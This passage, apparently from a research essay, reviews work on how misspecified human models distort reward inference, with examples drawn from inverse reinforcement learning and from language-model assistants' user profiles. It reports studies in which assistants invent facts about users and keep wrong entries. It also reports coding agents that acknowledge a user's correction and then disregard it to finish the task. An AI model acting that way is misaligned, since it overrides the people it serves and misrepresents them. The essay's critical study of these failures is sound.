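Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for an AI that has the wrong discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step they wait. With the settings of their grid experiments, the limit is 500 when the AI assumes 0.98 and the person uses 0.97, but the squared error in the reward could not exceed 4 in those experiments.

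The experiments therefore matter more than the formula. In three eight-by-four grids, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction at each step. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. The AI had to infer the value of the goal. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations of a pilot who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward increased with the error in the human model, but less than proportionally and without sudden jumps.

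Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten, then shifted the AI's human model in stages from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the human model became more accurate.

These results describe typical behaviour better than the adversarial construction does, but the tests were easy because the AI had only one number to infer and the improved models were blends that already contained the correct answer. Real attempts to model people may fix one bias while leaving or worsening another.

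Dragan returned to the results in a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, saying that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost" and concluding that better human models would probably lead to better reward models. Dragan also admitted having made little progress in modelling people after years of trying, and hoped that large AI models' understanding of human behaviour would help.

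### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set a stricter test. The AI sees the person's complete behaviour and chooses a reward that reproduces it under its human model. Skalse and Abate call the model robust to an error if every reward the AI could choose this way is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that both rewards make the same courses of action best or, more strictly, that they rank all courses of action identically.

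| Human model | Errors that leave the best course of action unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person still takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong inverse temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy (people seek reward plus a bonus for acting randomly) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

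The difference between the two columns matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose someone likes chocolate best, then vanilla, then strawberry, but picks chocolate 60% of the time, vanilla 15% and strawberry 25%. A model that assumes the person is noisily rational correctly ranks chocolate first but puts strawberry above vanilla, so an AI using it will bring strawberry instead of vanilla when the shop runs out of chocolate. Alice's choices fail even the weaker test of revealing the best option, because she mostly waits when starting early would be best.

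The tolerance for a wrong inverse temperature matches what Milli and colleagues found for their maximum-likelihood robot. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that, in the maximum causal entropy model, this tolerance holds even when the error in the weight varies with the person's reward.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model, which is the AI's account of how actions lead to outcomes. But in their 2022 analysis, Skalse and Abate counted any departure from exact equivalence as a failure. They presumed that small errors in the discount factor or transition model would do little harm, and left the question for later work.

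### A slightly wrong model of the world

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all courses of action identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the AI's transition model is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one.

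A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A person walks on a floor where 1% of sideways steps slip diagonally. They value every step to the right at 1 and every step to the left at −1, whether or not the step slips, so they walk right. The AI believes that steps never slip. It can correctly infer the value of straight steps, but it can't learn the value of diagonal ones from the person's behaviour, because in its model they never happen.

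Suppose the AI gives diagonal steps to the right a value of −199 and diagonal steps to the left a value of 199. Its model still reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. But on the real floor, trying to step right is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1, and trying to step left is worth 1. If the AI later learns about the slipping and plans with this reward, it will try to step left, which is the wrong way.

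If the floor slipped only 0.1% of the time, the false value would have to be −1,999. The smaller the error in the transition model, the more extreme the false reward has to be, so a sensible prior would rule out many of these cases. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and if the designers leave it out, their AI has the same problem as the one that had never considered chocolate.

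They prove the same result for the discount factor. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and the AI assumes 0.91. If the reward for one step goes up by 91 and the reward for the next goes down by 100, the AI's model predicts no change in behaviour, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. The AI therefore cannot tell the original rewards from the changed ones, however long it watches the person. With the person's real discount factor, the two steps together are worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1 more than before, which could reverse a close decision.

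Another theorem covers small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. If the human model varies smoothly with the reward, as the noisily rational model does, an arbitrarily small error can allow a completely reversed ranking. For example, someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time seems to prefer coffee if the AI underestimates that figure by 0.2 percentage points. Little is at stake for this person, but the distance depends only on the ranking, not on how much they care. Skalse and Abate are not too concerned by such cases alone, but they show that fixing the size of the reward would not exclude them, because a large reward can still hardly depend on what the person does.

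These theorems all concern worst cases. One pair of rewards that the AI might confuse breaks the guarantee, even if the AI would do well for most people. Skalse and Abate still conclude that using IRL to learn what people want requires caution.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the numerical distance between rewards, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite ways. The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when one reward clearly fits best, while Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward that fits could be badly wrong. Neither approach establishes how often real human biases are of the harmful kind.

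### Combining kinds of feedback and changing the environment

An error in the model of one kind of feedback may do less harm if the AI can compare that feedback with other kinds. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a simulated person halts the AI when it has done badly enough. Each kind had its own human model, but all four had to fit the same reward. The researchers then changed how the simulated person gave one kind of feedback, without telling the AI.

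An AI trained on all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its original performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were changed, while AIs trained on a single kind kept as little as 10%. An AI that misjudged how readily the person would stop it could therefore still learn what they wanted from the other feedback. But when the demonstrator was noisier than the AI assumed, the AI trained on all four kinds kept only 38% to 50% of its performance, about as little as when all four were wrong.

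This error amounts to a wrong inverse temperature, which is harmless according to the theorems. But here the AI had only one demonstration in each grid, and it could not rescale the reward to compensate because the same reward also had to fit the other feedback. Part of the loss may also come from the noisier demonstration being less informative in itself. These results are averages over ten runs in small grids with simulated feedback, so they may not hold in other cases.

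Watching a person in several environments can also help. If the human model is right, as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the remaining ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to demonstrators who do not quite fit the model. The learned reward then performs almost as well in the tested environments as the demonstrator does. The error shrinks as the AI collects more demonstrations, except for the part due to the demonstrator's own mistakes.

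In this analysis, a wrong inverse temperature does some harm, because the measure of performance includes a bonus for randomness and so depends on the scale of the reward. The limit on the harm grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 10% mismatch is one twenty-fifth of the limit for a 50% mismatch. This worst case is much milder than Skalse and Abate's, but it rests on stronger assumptions. The AI must know how each environment works, and the demonstrator must act in all of them like a noisily rational person with nearly the right preferences, which an addicted smoker who wants to quit does not do.

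## Language-model assistants that hold a wrong profile of the user

Unlike the AIs in the earlier examples, assistants built on language models usually don't keep explicit probabilities over what a person might want. But many now remember their users between conversations, and those memories can be wrong. An assistant that has noted that you love vanilla might keep recommending it after you say you prefer chocolate. In studies from 2026, assistants invented things about their users, rarely deleted them, and repeated behaviour that users had corrected. Few of the experiments could have detected explaining away, but most of these failures seem to have simpler causes.

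### How an assistant builds a profile

A typical memory system extracts claims about the user from a conversation, such as "allergic to peanuts", and stores them as short notes or as a graph of linked facts. When the user makes a new request, the system searches for stored claims that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's prompt. Some assistants instead give the model the whole history. Either way, much of the evidence is indirect, because people often reveal preferences in passing. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help polishing an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and the assistant later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

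A note in the profile usually has no probability attached, no rival hypotheses, and no model of how often someone who loves vanilla would ask for chocolate. A guess from one remark can look the same as something the user has said ten times. A Bayesian AI with odds of 999 to 1 on vanilla needed three requests for chocolate before it favored chocolate, but a memory system might delete its note after one request or never delete it at all.

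Confidence, a wrong human model and a missing hypothesis were the three obstacles to correction in the ice cream example. The missing hypothesis should matter least for a language-model assistant, because it can write down any preference that a person can put into words. The other two obstacles remain possible. The assistant reads each new message with the profile already in its prompt, so a wrong note can affect how it interprets a correction.

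Suppose a user says they prefer chocolate, and the assistant later brings vanilla. This could happen for at least four reasons:

| Reason | What happened to the correction |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The assistant never stored it, or deleted it |
| Poor retrieval | The assistant stored it, but its search did not find it |
| Failure to act | The correction was in the prompt, but the model did not apply it |
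| Confident wrong belief | The model considered it and still concluded that the user prefers vanilla |

Only the last of these is the failure that the theory describes.

### Invented entries that stay in the profile

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how much assistants make up about users. The researchers gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, then had the models do six personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. A separate model checked whether the three facts supported each claim in the answers. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about which claims went beyond the facts.

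Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond the evidence, though such claims may still be true. Some relied on stereotypes, such as that a software engineer's flat must be modern and functional, and others had no basis at all. These rates are partly due to the tasks, because the prompt told the models to be specific, and nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing something. The rate was 58% for the home task and 27% for the gift task. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer, the judge found fault with just 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims.

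An invented detail does more harm if it enters the profile and stays there. In a small pilot, the models updated their profiles of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred entries to 125, counting both sound and unsupported inferences. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. At those rates, an entry from the first round has a 70% to 97% chance of still being in the profile at the eighth.

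No model removed an entry because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it in round seven, after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. But the researchers had prompted the models not to remove entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and the remark about the trip did so only by implication. The pilot therefore shows that wrong entries can persist, but not that a model would keep one after an explicit correction.

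Two models had the opposite problem under the same prompt. GPT-5.4-nano dropped 82% of its entries per round and Qwen3-8B dropped 70%, which is closer to forgetting the entries than revising them.

A model's own assessment is also a poor guide to how much it invents. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49%. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43%. For most models, however, these self-checks were reasonably good at identifying which of the model's own answers were worse.

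### Knowing a preference without acting on it

An assistant can also have the right information but fail to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 fictional users. They asked each system about a preference directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately gave it a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic.

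Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16% with the whole history and 55% with Mem0, an open-source memory system that stores extracted facts. Across the systems, preferences about health were the least likely to affect the answer, followed by those about therapy and emotions.

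The researchers then examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 could recall a preference but did not act on it:

- In 31% of cases, it acted once they put the original conversation into its prompt, so Mem0's search had been at fault.
- In 53%, it acted only once they stated the preference outright, so it had not understood the conversation.
- In 16%, it failed even then.

In about 84% of these cases, the model complied once the preference was clear, which suggests it had not been rejecting the preference. The model may have explained the preference away in some of the remaining 16%, but simply neglecting it would produce the same result.

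### Applying a preference where it does not fit

The reverse also happens, when an assistant applies a correct note when it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. The assistant recommends fast tracks. This is closer to the failure in the theory than forgetting is, because the profile overrides what the person has just asked for.

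Feng, Gan and colleagues asked four models to decide whether a remembered preference should determine the answer, merely contribute to it, or play no part. When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time, and the models did much worse, even though the prompt told them to consider whether it applied:

| | Correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference | Correctly ignored all of several irrelevant preferences |
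|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |

The researchers concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 in both tests, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst with a single preference and best with several. Four models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

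### What happens after a correction

In *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models had to update a profile after a new conversation by keeping entries, adding new ones or changing those that no longer held. The benchmark used 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, plus new dialogues that a language model wrote to test the updates. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78, where 1 means the updated entries matched the reference exactly. That is only 0.06 below the score the two human annotators got when compared with each other (0.84). The score combines all three kinds of update, so a model could do well overall and still be bad at changing entries that no longer hold.

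Another type of test in the benchmark reveals more about false beliefs. For example, if someone who once played a student in a role-play later asks for help with a CV, the assistant should not list them as a student. GPT-4.1-mini passed 26% of these tests, and each of the seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues added to it lowered the score, to between 14% and 22%. When the assistant fails, its implicit human model is wrong because it treats lines spoken in character as facts about the speaker. Some models did much better, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 84% of the tests.

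The most direct evidence about explicit corrections comes from coding agents. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected 142 cases from one user's work in which the agent had done something that the user corrected. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up its temporary files. The task prompts left out the preferences, and six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

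| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as plain text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as plain text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, and a checker that tested the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences the user had already expressed. Poor retrieval explains part of this, since the agents did better when given the rules directly, but even then they broke almost half. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plans and then didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues do not describe any agent deciding that the user hadn't meant the correction, although that would look much the same to the user as ignoring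 it.

### Giving way too easily

An assistant that changes its profile whenever the user objects has the opposite fault. People misremember, exaggerate and say things in anger, and an assistant may abandon a well-supported belief to agree with them. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how small errors can add up. Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 on a correct preference, and one remark in five misleadingly lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by 0.5. If it believes every remark and the others leave the odds unchanged, its odds will fall to even after about 22 remarks, although the person's preference never changed.

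Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PERSIST, tests whether an assistant keeps to a user's established preference. Each conversation first establishes the preference, then adds ambiguous hints, and finally applies social pressure, such as an appeal to authority or urgency. The assistant should keep the original preference or ask for clarification. This is the right response only because the benchmark has established the preference correctly. If the profile were wrong, an assistant that resisted the user's objections in the same way would repeat the failure in the ice cream example. PERSIST alone therefore can't distinguish sound judgement from stubbornness, and they use separate tests for people who really change their minds.

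Research in another field suggests that language models may be more prone to overreact to new evidence than to resist it. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose experiments using seven existing datasets on topics such as proteins and catalysts. After each batch of results, the researchers estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and its choices.

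Akke and colleagues used the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move next, because if it expected to become more confident, it would be more confident already. If strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, the agent is entrenching itself, and if they tend to weaken, it is overreacting to new data. After correcting for measurement noise, which can make a rational agent seem to overreact, they found that the models overreacted rather than clung to their prior beliefs. The largest change came after the first results.

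This doesn't settle how an assistant would respond to a correction, since it could dismiss a person's objection as embarrassment or a bad mood, which it couldn't do with a laboratory result. Akke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models did become entrenched when forecasting events and reviewing academic papers. Those models reasoned repeatedly without new data, much as an assistant might if it kept revising a profile without hearing from the user.

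A model's stated beliefs may also differ from the information it holds internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three models in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. In four of five tests, a simple statistical readout of a model's internal state was more accurate than its stated belief. Choosing the best move based on the readout would have improved the result in about 95% of games. If the same is true of user profiles, an assistant that says you prefer chocolate could still act as if you didn't.

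### Designs that store beliefs and revise them

TellOnce is also the name of a system that Zhou and colleagues designed for agents that have access to a correction but don't follow it. The system turns the correction into a rule, records where the rule applies and any exceptions, and where possible prepares a check on the agent's work. Later feedback can revise or replace a rule, and the user's current instructions take precedence over all rules.

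Zhou and colleagues trained TellOnce on corrections from simulated users, then froze its rules and gave the agents new tasks. On one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39% of cases with TellOnce, compared with 82% with the best rival memory system. When the agent received the same relevant rules as plain text, it violated a preference in 56% of cases, so much of the gain came from checking. On a travel-planning benchmark, the violation rate was already low with the best rival, at 16%, and fell to 13% with TellOnce. The agents' task performance stayed about the same.

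For preferences that don't fit the request, Feng, Gan and colleagues return to Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, profile) ∝ P(request | intent, profile) × P(intent | profile)

The first factor on the right is a human model. For each possible intent, a language model generates the request the user would be likely to make, then compares it with the real one. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep music counts against that intent. The method ranks the intents on each factor and adds the ranks. It judged every preference correctly in 24% of cases, against 7% for the best alternative in the same comparison, and fixed about 80% of the failures collected from a commercial assistant. But it relies on the language model's predictions of how people phrase requests, and if those are wrong, the method can misread people with apparent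 justification.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the profile in words but adds some of the information a probability would convey. Each entry gives a claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. The system rewrites the entries from the stored history whenever the history or the request changes, so an invented entry does not automatically carry over into the next version.

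Two agents with this memory correctly answered 53.7% and 48.4% of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user. With the best rival memory for each agent, they scored 48.9% and 43.8%. They did better with the full history, scoring 56.9% and 52.7%. Most of the improvement came from training the system to select what mattered for each request, and the extra fields for evidence, scope and status added less than two percentage points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has particular trouble with preferences that users have retracted.

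Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, CORE, comes closest to the theory's Bayesian agents because it keeps a probability for each possible preference. It first decides whether to commit a new remark to the profile, defer judgement or ignore the remark. If it commits, it multiplies the old probability of each preference v by exp(g × Δ(v)), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Δ(v) is a score for how well the remark supports v, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the remark may change the profile.

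Suppose CORE is 90% sure that a user prefers vanilla, and a request for chocolate scores 3 points higher for chocolate than for vanilla. With g at 1, the probability of vanilla falls to 31%. With g at 0.2, it falls only to 83%, and if CORE defers, the probability stays at 90%. Zhang and colleagues report that CORE followed users' preferences and withstood pressure better than the methods they compared it with.

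These safeguards could also protect a wrong profile. One input to g is how much the new evidence conflicts with the existing belief, so CORE could learn to discount a remark because it contradicts the profile. Any remark that corrects a wrong profile will contradict it. CORE also uses its existing beliefs to score the remark, whereas in Bayes' rule the likelihood does not depend on the prior. If CORE scores a request for chocolate as weak evidence because the profile already lists vanilla as the user's preference, it counts that belief twice.

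## Nonparametric models of preferences

A language-model assistant can write down almost any preference, but the AIs in the earlier examples could only choose from a set that their designers had fixed, which might leave out chocolate. Nonparametric models, the first of the "standard approaches" on the commenter's list, reduce this risk. Their number of parameters can grow as data arrive, so designers exclude fewer preferences in advance.

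Researchers have tried three main kinds in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL):

| Model | What it leaves open | What designers still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | The shape of the reward function | The features, and how quickly the reward can change with them |
| Dirichlet process | The number of preference types | The features, and how readily the model adds a type |
| Indian buffet process | Which combinations of features matter | The basic features |

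### Gaussian processes and the reason to ask

In the heating example, the robot's reward was a weighted sum of features, so no weights could make leaving the heating alone the best action. A Gaussian process allows any reasonably smooth function of the features, including one that peaks in the middle. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards at two points are correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

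k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how far what the AI learns at one point carries over to others. Suppose x is a change in room temperature in degrees, ℓ is 1, and the AI's prior variance for the reward is 1 at every temperature. It then gets one measurement of the reward at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.01. Its remaining variance at any x is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01:

| Change in temperature | Remaining variance |
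|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9999 |

The AI now knows how much the person likes the room as it is, but almost nothing about how much they would like it three degrees warmer. An AI that used a single weight for warmth would apply what it learned about that weight to every temperature.

This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask before acting. Suppose the measured reward was 1, and the AI is considering a plan to raise the temperature by three degrees. In the off-switch game, its expected payoff would be about 0.01 if it acted and about 0.4 if it deferred to a rational person. The AI would gain almost nothing by asking about a plan to leave the temperature alone.

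The protection depends on the length scale. If ℓ were 10, the variance at three degrees would be only about 0.1, and the AI would be fairly sure about a temperature it had never tried. In *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) list the difficulty of choosing a kernel among the main limitations of Gaussian processes. With the kernel fixed, the variance also depends on where the AI has taken measurements but not on the results. A measurement of 8 at x = 0 would be extremely improbable under the prior, yet it would leave the same variance of 0.01.

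### Adding preference types and combining features

A Dirichlet process sorts demonstrations into groups that share a reward function. Before the AI looks at the next demonstration, the probability that it belongs to an existing group is proportional to the group's size. The probability that it starts a new group is α/(α + M), where M is the number of demonstrations so far and α is the concentration parameter. With α = 1 and 99 demonstrations, the probability of a new group is 1%. This probability falls as M grows but never reaches zero.

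The Indian buffet process is named after an analogy in which customers choose from an endless row of dishes. Each customer tends to take dishes that earlier customers took, and sometimes tries new ones. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) uses a version in which the customers are basic features, such as "within three cells of a red object", and the dishes are combinations of features that affect the reward. The AI infers how many combinations there are and which features belong to each.

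### What the experiments found

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) tested their method on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Only two of the colours affected the reward. Cells near both were good, and cells near only the first were bad. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the method consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, and it still worked with up to ten irrelevant colours.

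Levine and colleagues also simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible except near police. With discrete features, their method was only modestly better than other methods on the training roads, but much better on new roads. It also outperformed them when learning from human demonstrations. They deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and expected simpler methods to do about as well when designers already know the right features. To predict rewards in new places, they used only the Gaussian process's mean. They suggested that its variance could be used to decide where to ask for more demonstrations, but did not test this.

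Gaussian processes do worse when similar situations have very different rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) used a grid of red and blue dots where a cell was worth 1 if its three-by-three neighbourhood contained four blue dots and −1 if it contained five. An ordinary Gaussian process did well on the grid it was trained on but much worse on new grids. A deep Gaussian process, which first learns a new representation of the features, did significantly better on the new grids.

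*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process to group demonstrations. Choi and Kim collected 12 recordings of four people playing a Mario game in different styles. Their method sorted the recordings into five groups, splitting one player's between two groups and putting one recording by a player who liked collecting coins with the expert's. In a driving simulation with three styles, acting on the learned rewards lost 0.35 units of value on average, compared with 0.52 when an AI learned from each demonstration separately.

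Choi and Kim's buffet model needed four combinations of features to describe a reward on the coloured grid, while an earlier method produced 21. They also trained it on 500 trips by San Francisco taxis. It correctly predicted 86.3% of turns on trips it had not seen, against 85.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for always taking the shortest path. The model described the drivers' preferences in readable terms, such as a strong dislike of hard left turns.

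This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Fitting a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix, which takes about eight times as long when the number of points doubles, so Levine and colleagues used a subset of the points. Dirichlet process methods repeatedly compute how someone with each candidate reward would behave. In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath reported in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* that their implementation took 134 seconds to sort 20 demonstrations on a ten-by-ten grid into two preference types. It sorted them perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where 0 is chance. Eight parallel workers made a shorter run 4.79 times as fast, but the score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Katupilla and Lakshminath traced the drop to how the program merged the workers' results, which they think they can fix.

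With three types, the score was only 0.48 to 0.58, because people with different preferences often behaved alike. One grid contained no blue objects, so people who liked blue showed it only by tending to avoid red.

Even when the AI sorted people perfectly, it had not necessarily learned their preferences. With two types, the average distance between the true and inferred weights was 1.355, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 means they are unrelated. Many different weights can produce similar behaviour, so the AI can group people correctly and still misjudge what they would want in other situations.

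### Ice cream with an open-ended list

A Dirichlet process can let an AI learn a preference that was missing from its model. Suppose the AI knows only about vanilla and strawberry lovers, with odds of 999 to 1 for vanilla, but now gives a 1% probability to a new type that is equally likely to favour any of 20 flavours. The probability that the person prefers chocolate then starts at 1 in 2,000. As before, chocolate lovers ask for chocolate 95% of the time, while vanilla lovers ask for it by mistake 1% of the time and strawberry lovers 4%. If lovers of the other flavours also do so 1% of the time, two requests for chocolate raise the probability that the person prefers it to about 82%. Without the new type, the AI eventually settled on strawberry.

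The open list of preferences doesn't help an AI that believes embarrassed vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, because nonparametric IRL generally adds new preferences without changing the model of how people act on them. Katupilla and Lakshminath, for example, assume that everyone is noisily rational with an inverse temperature of 5.

A more flexible model of preferences can even hide an error in the human model. Alice put off her paper until the last day, which an AI that assumed she was rational could not explain well. An AI that could give writing a different reward each day might conclude that she wanted to write on the last day and not before. This fits her behaviour perfectly, so the AI would no longer have a poor fit to warn it that its human model was wrong. It could also explain away her request for help with starting earlier next time.

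Designers could make the human model nonparametric too. But if they restricted neither that model nor the preferences, any preferences would fit any behaviour, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

A nonparametric model also cannot use a feature that the AI does not perceive. Suppose the person likes the room as it is, except when a baby is sleeping there, and the AI perceives only the temperature. The Gaussian process represents leaving the heating alone as the same point, x = 0, with or without the baby. Its variance at that point is 0.01, so the AI is confident about a situation it has never encountered and sees no reason to ask.

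Jin and colleagues call reliance on predefined features a bottleneck, and Choi and Kim assume that an expert supplies every relevant basic feature. Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, object that this selects features rather than learning them. Their buffet model predicts actions directly, without inferring a reward. It learns features from recorded situations and actions, but it can build them only from what the recordings contain. Feature traces, which let people teach a robot arm new features, address this limitation better than a more flexible prior does.

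### Priors that never reach the truth

A Bayesian learner may not converge to the truth even if its hypothesis space includes it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that when the prior doesn't exclude the truth, Bayesian estimates of the outcomes' probabilities converge to the true ones if there are finitely many possible outcomes, but may not if there are infinitely many.

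Freedman constructed an example in 1963 that can be restated in terms of requests. Suppose a person has a 1/4 chance of asking for ice cream on any given day, and an AI records the number of days until each request. The AI's prior covers every possible distribution of waiting times and gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. Its posterior still converges to the distribution for a daily chance of 3/4, so the AI becomes certain that the average wait is a day and a third when it is really four days.

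One objection was that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman gave an example based on one that a statistician had proposed. Suppose a person has an ideal room temperature, θ, and their requests scatter symmetrically around it. The AI does not know how these errors are distributed, so it puts a Dirichlet process prior on their distribution, based on a Cauchy distribution, which has one peak and long tails.

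For some error distributions with three peaks, the AI never finds θ. With enough data, its estimate is too high by a fixed amount in about half of cases and too low by the same amount in the other half, although the plain average of the requests would converge to θ. The estimate is essentially the same as if the AI had assumed Cauchy-distributed errors, so the flexible prior barely helps. A flexible model of human error therefore may not keep the AI from inferring the wrong preference.

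In the same example, the estimate does converge if the errors have a single peak of a suitable kind. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studied an unknown function of infinitely many yes-or-no features and found that certain normal priors always led to the truth, while flat ones usually did not. But the AI cannot use its own calculations to determine which case it is in, because a Bayesian always assigns a probability of 1 to eventually finding the truth, by a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1948.

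### Small changes to the model

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) showed that when outcomes are continuous, an arbitrarily small change to a model can lead to almost any conclusion. In one example, an AI estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single precise observation of 0.5. The original model gives an estimate of 0.5. The altered model is almost the same, but makes values in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely, except under hypotheses where the average is close to 1. Observing 0.5 then favours those hypotheses, and the estimate rises to nearly 1. Hong and colleagues used a similar trick when they gave a simulated person a quirk near 0.99.

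Critics can object that the gap has to be exactly where the observation falls. Owhadi and colleagues answer that a worst-case analysis always uses the worst model for the data at hand. They also argue that the problem is hard to avoid without giving up learning. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, small changes do no harm, but the AI learns nothing from the data. In another of their examples, the highest possible estimate in that case is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if each hypothesis can give the data a probability within a factor of two of a reference model's, and to 0.99 if the factor is ten.

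Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered these challenges unanswered. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, pointed out that such results depend on the set of priors and on how one measures robustness. A later reply, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019), instead measures the change in the logarithm of the likelihood. It proves that, under mild assumptions, small enough changes have only a limited effect on the posterior. The two results are compatible because a billionfold drop in likelihood is a large change by this measure, however narrow the gap.

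The stability result guarantees less for an AI that is already confident, because the bounds on sensitivity loosen as the posterior concentrates. An AI choosing between tea and coffee has only two outcomes to model, so it avoids the brittleness that Owhadi and colleagues found in continuous systems. A robot arm that people can push in any direction and with any force has a continuous range of pushes to model, so it can be brittle in this way.

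## Safe Bayesian methods, which give the data less weight

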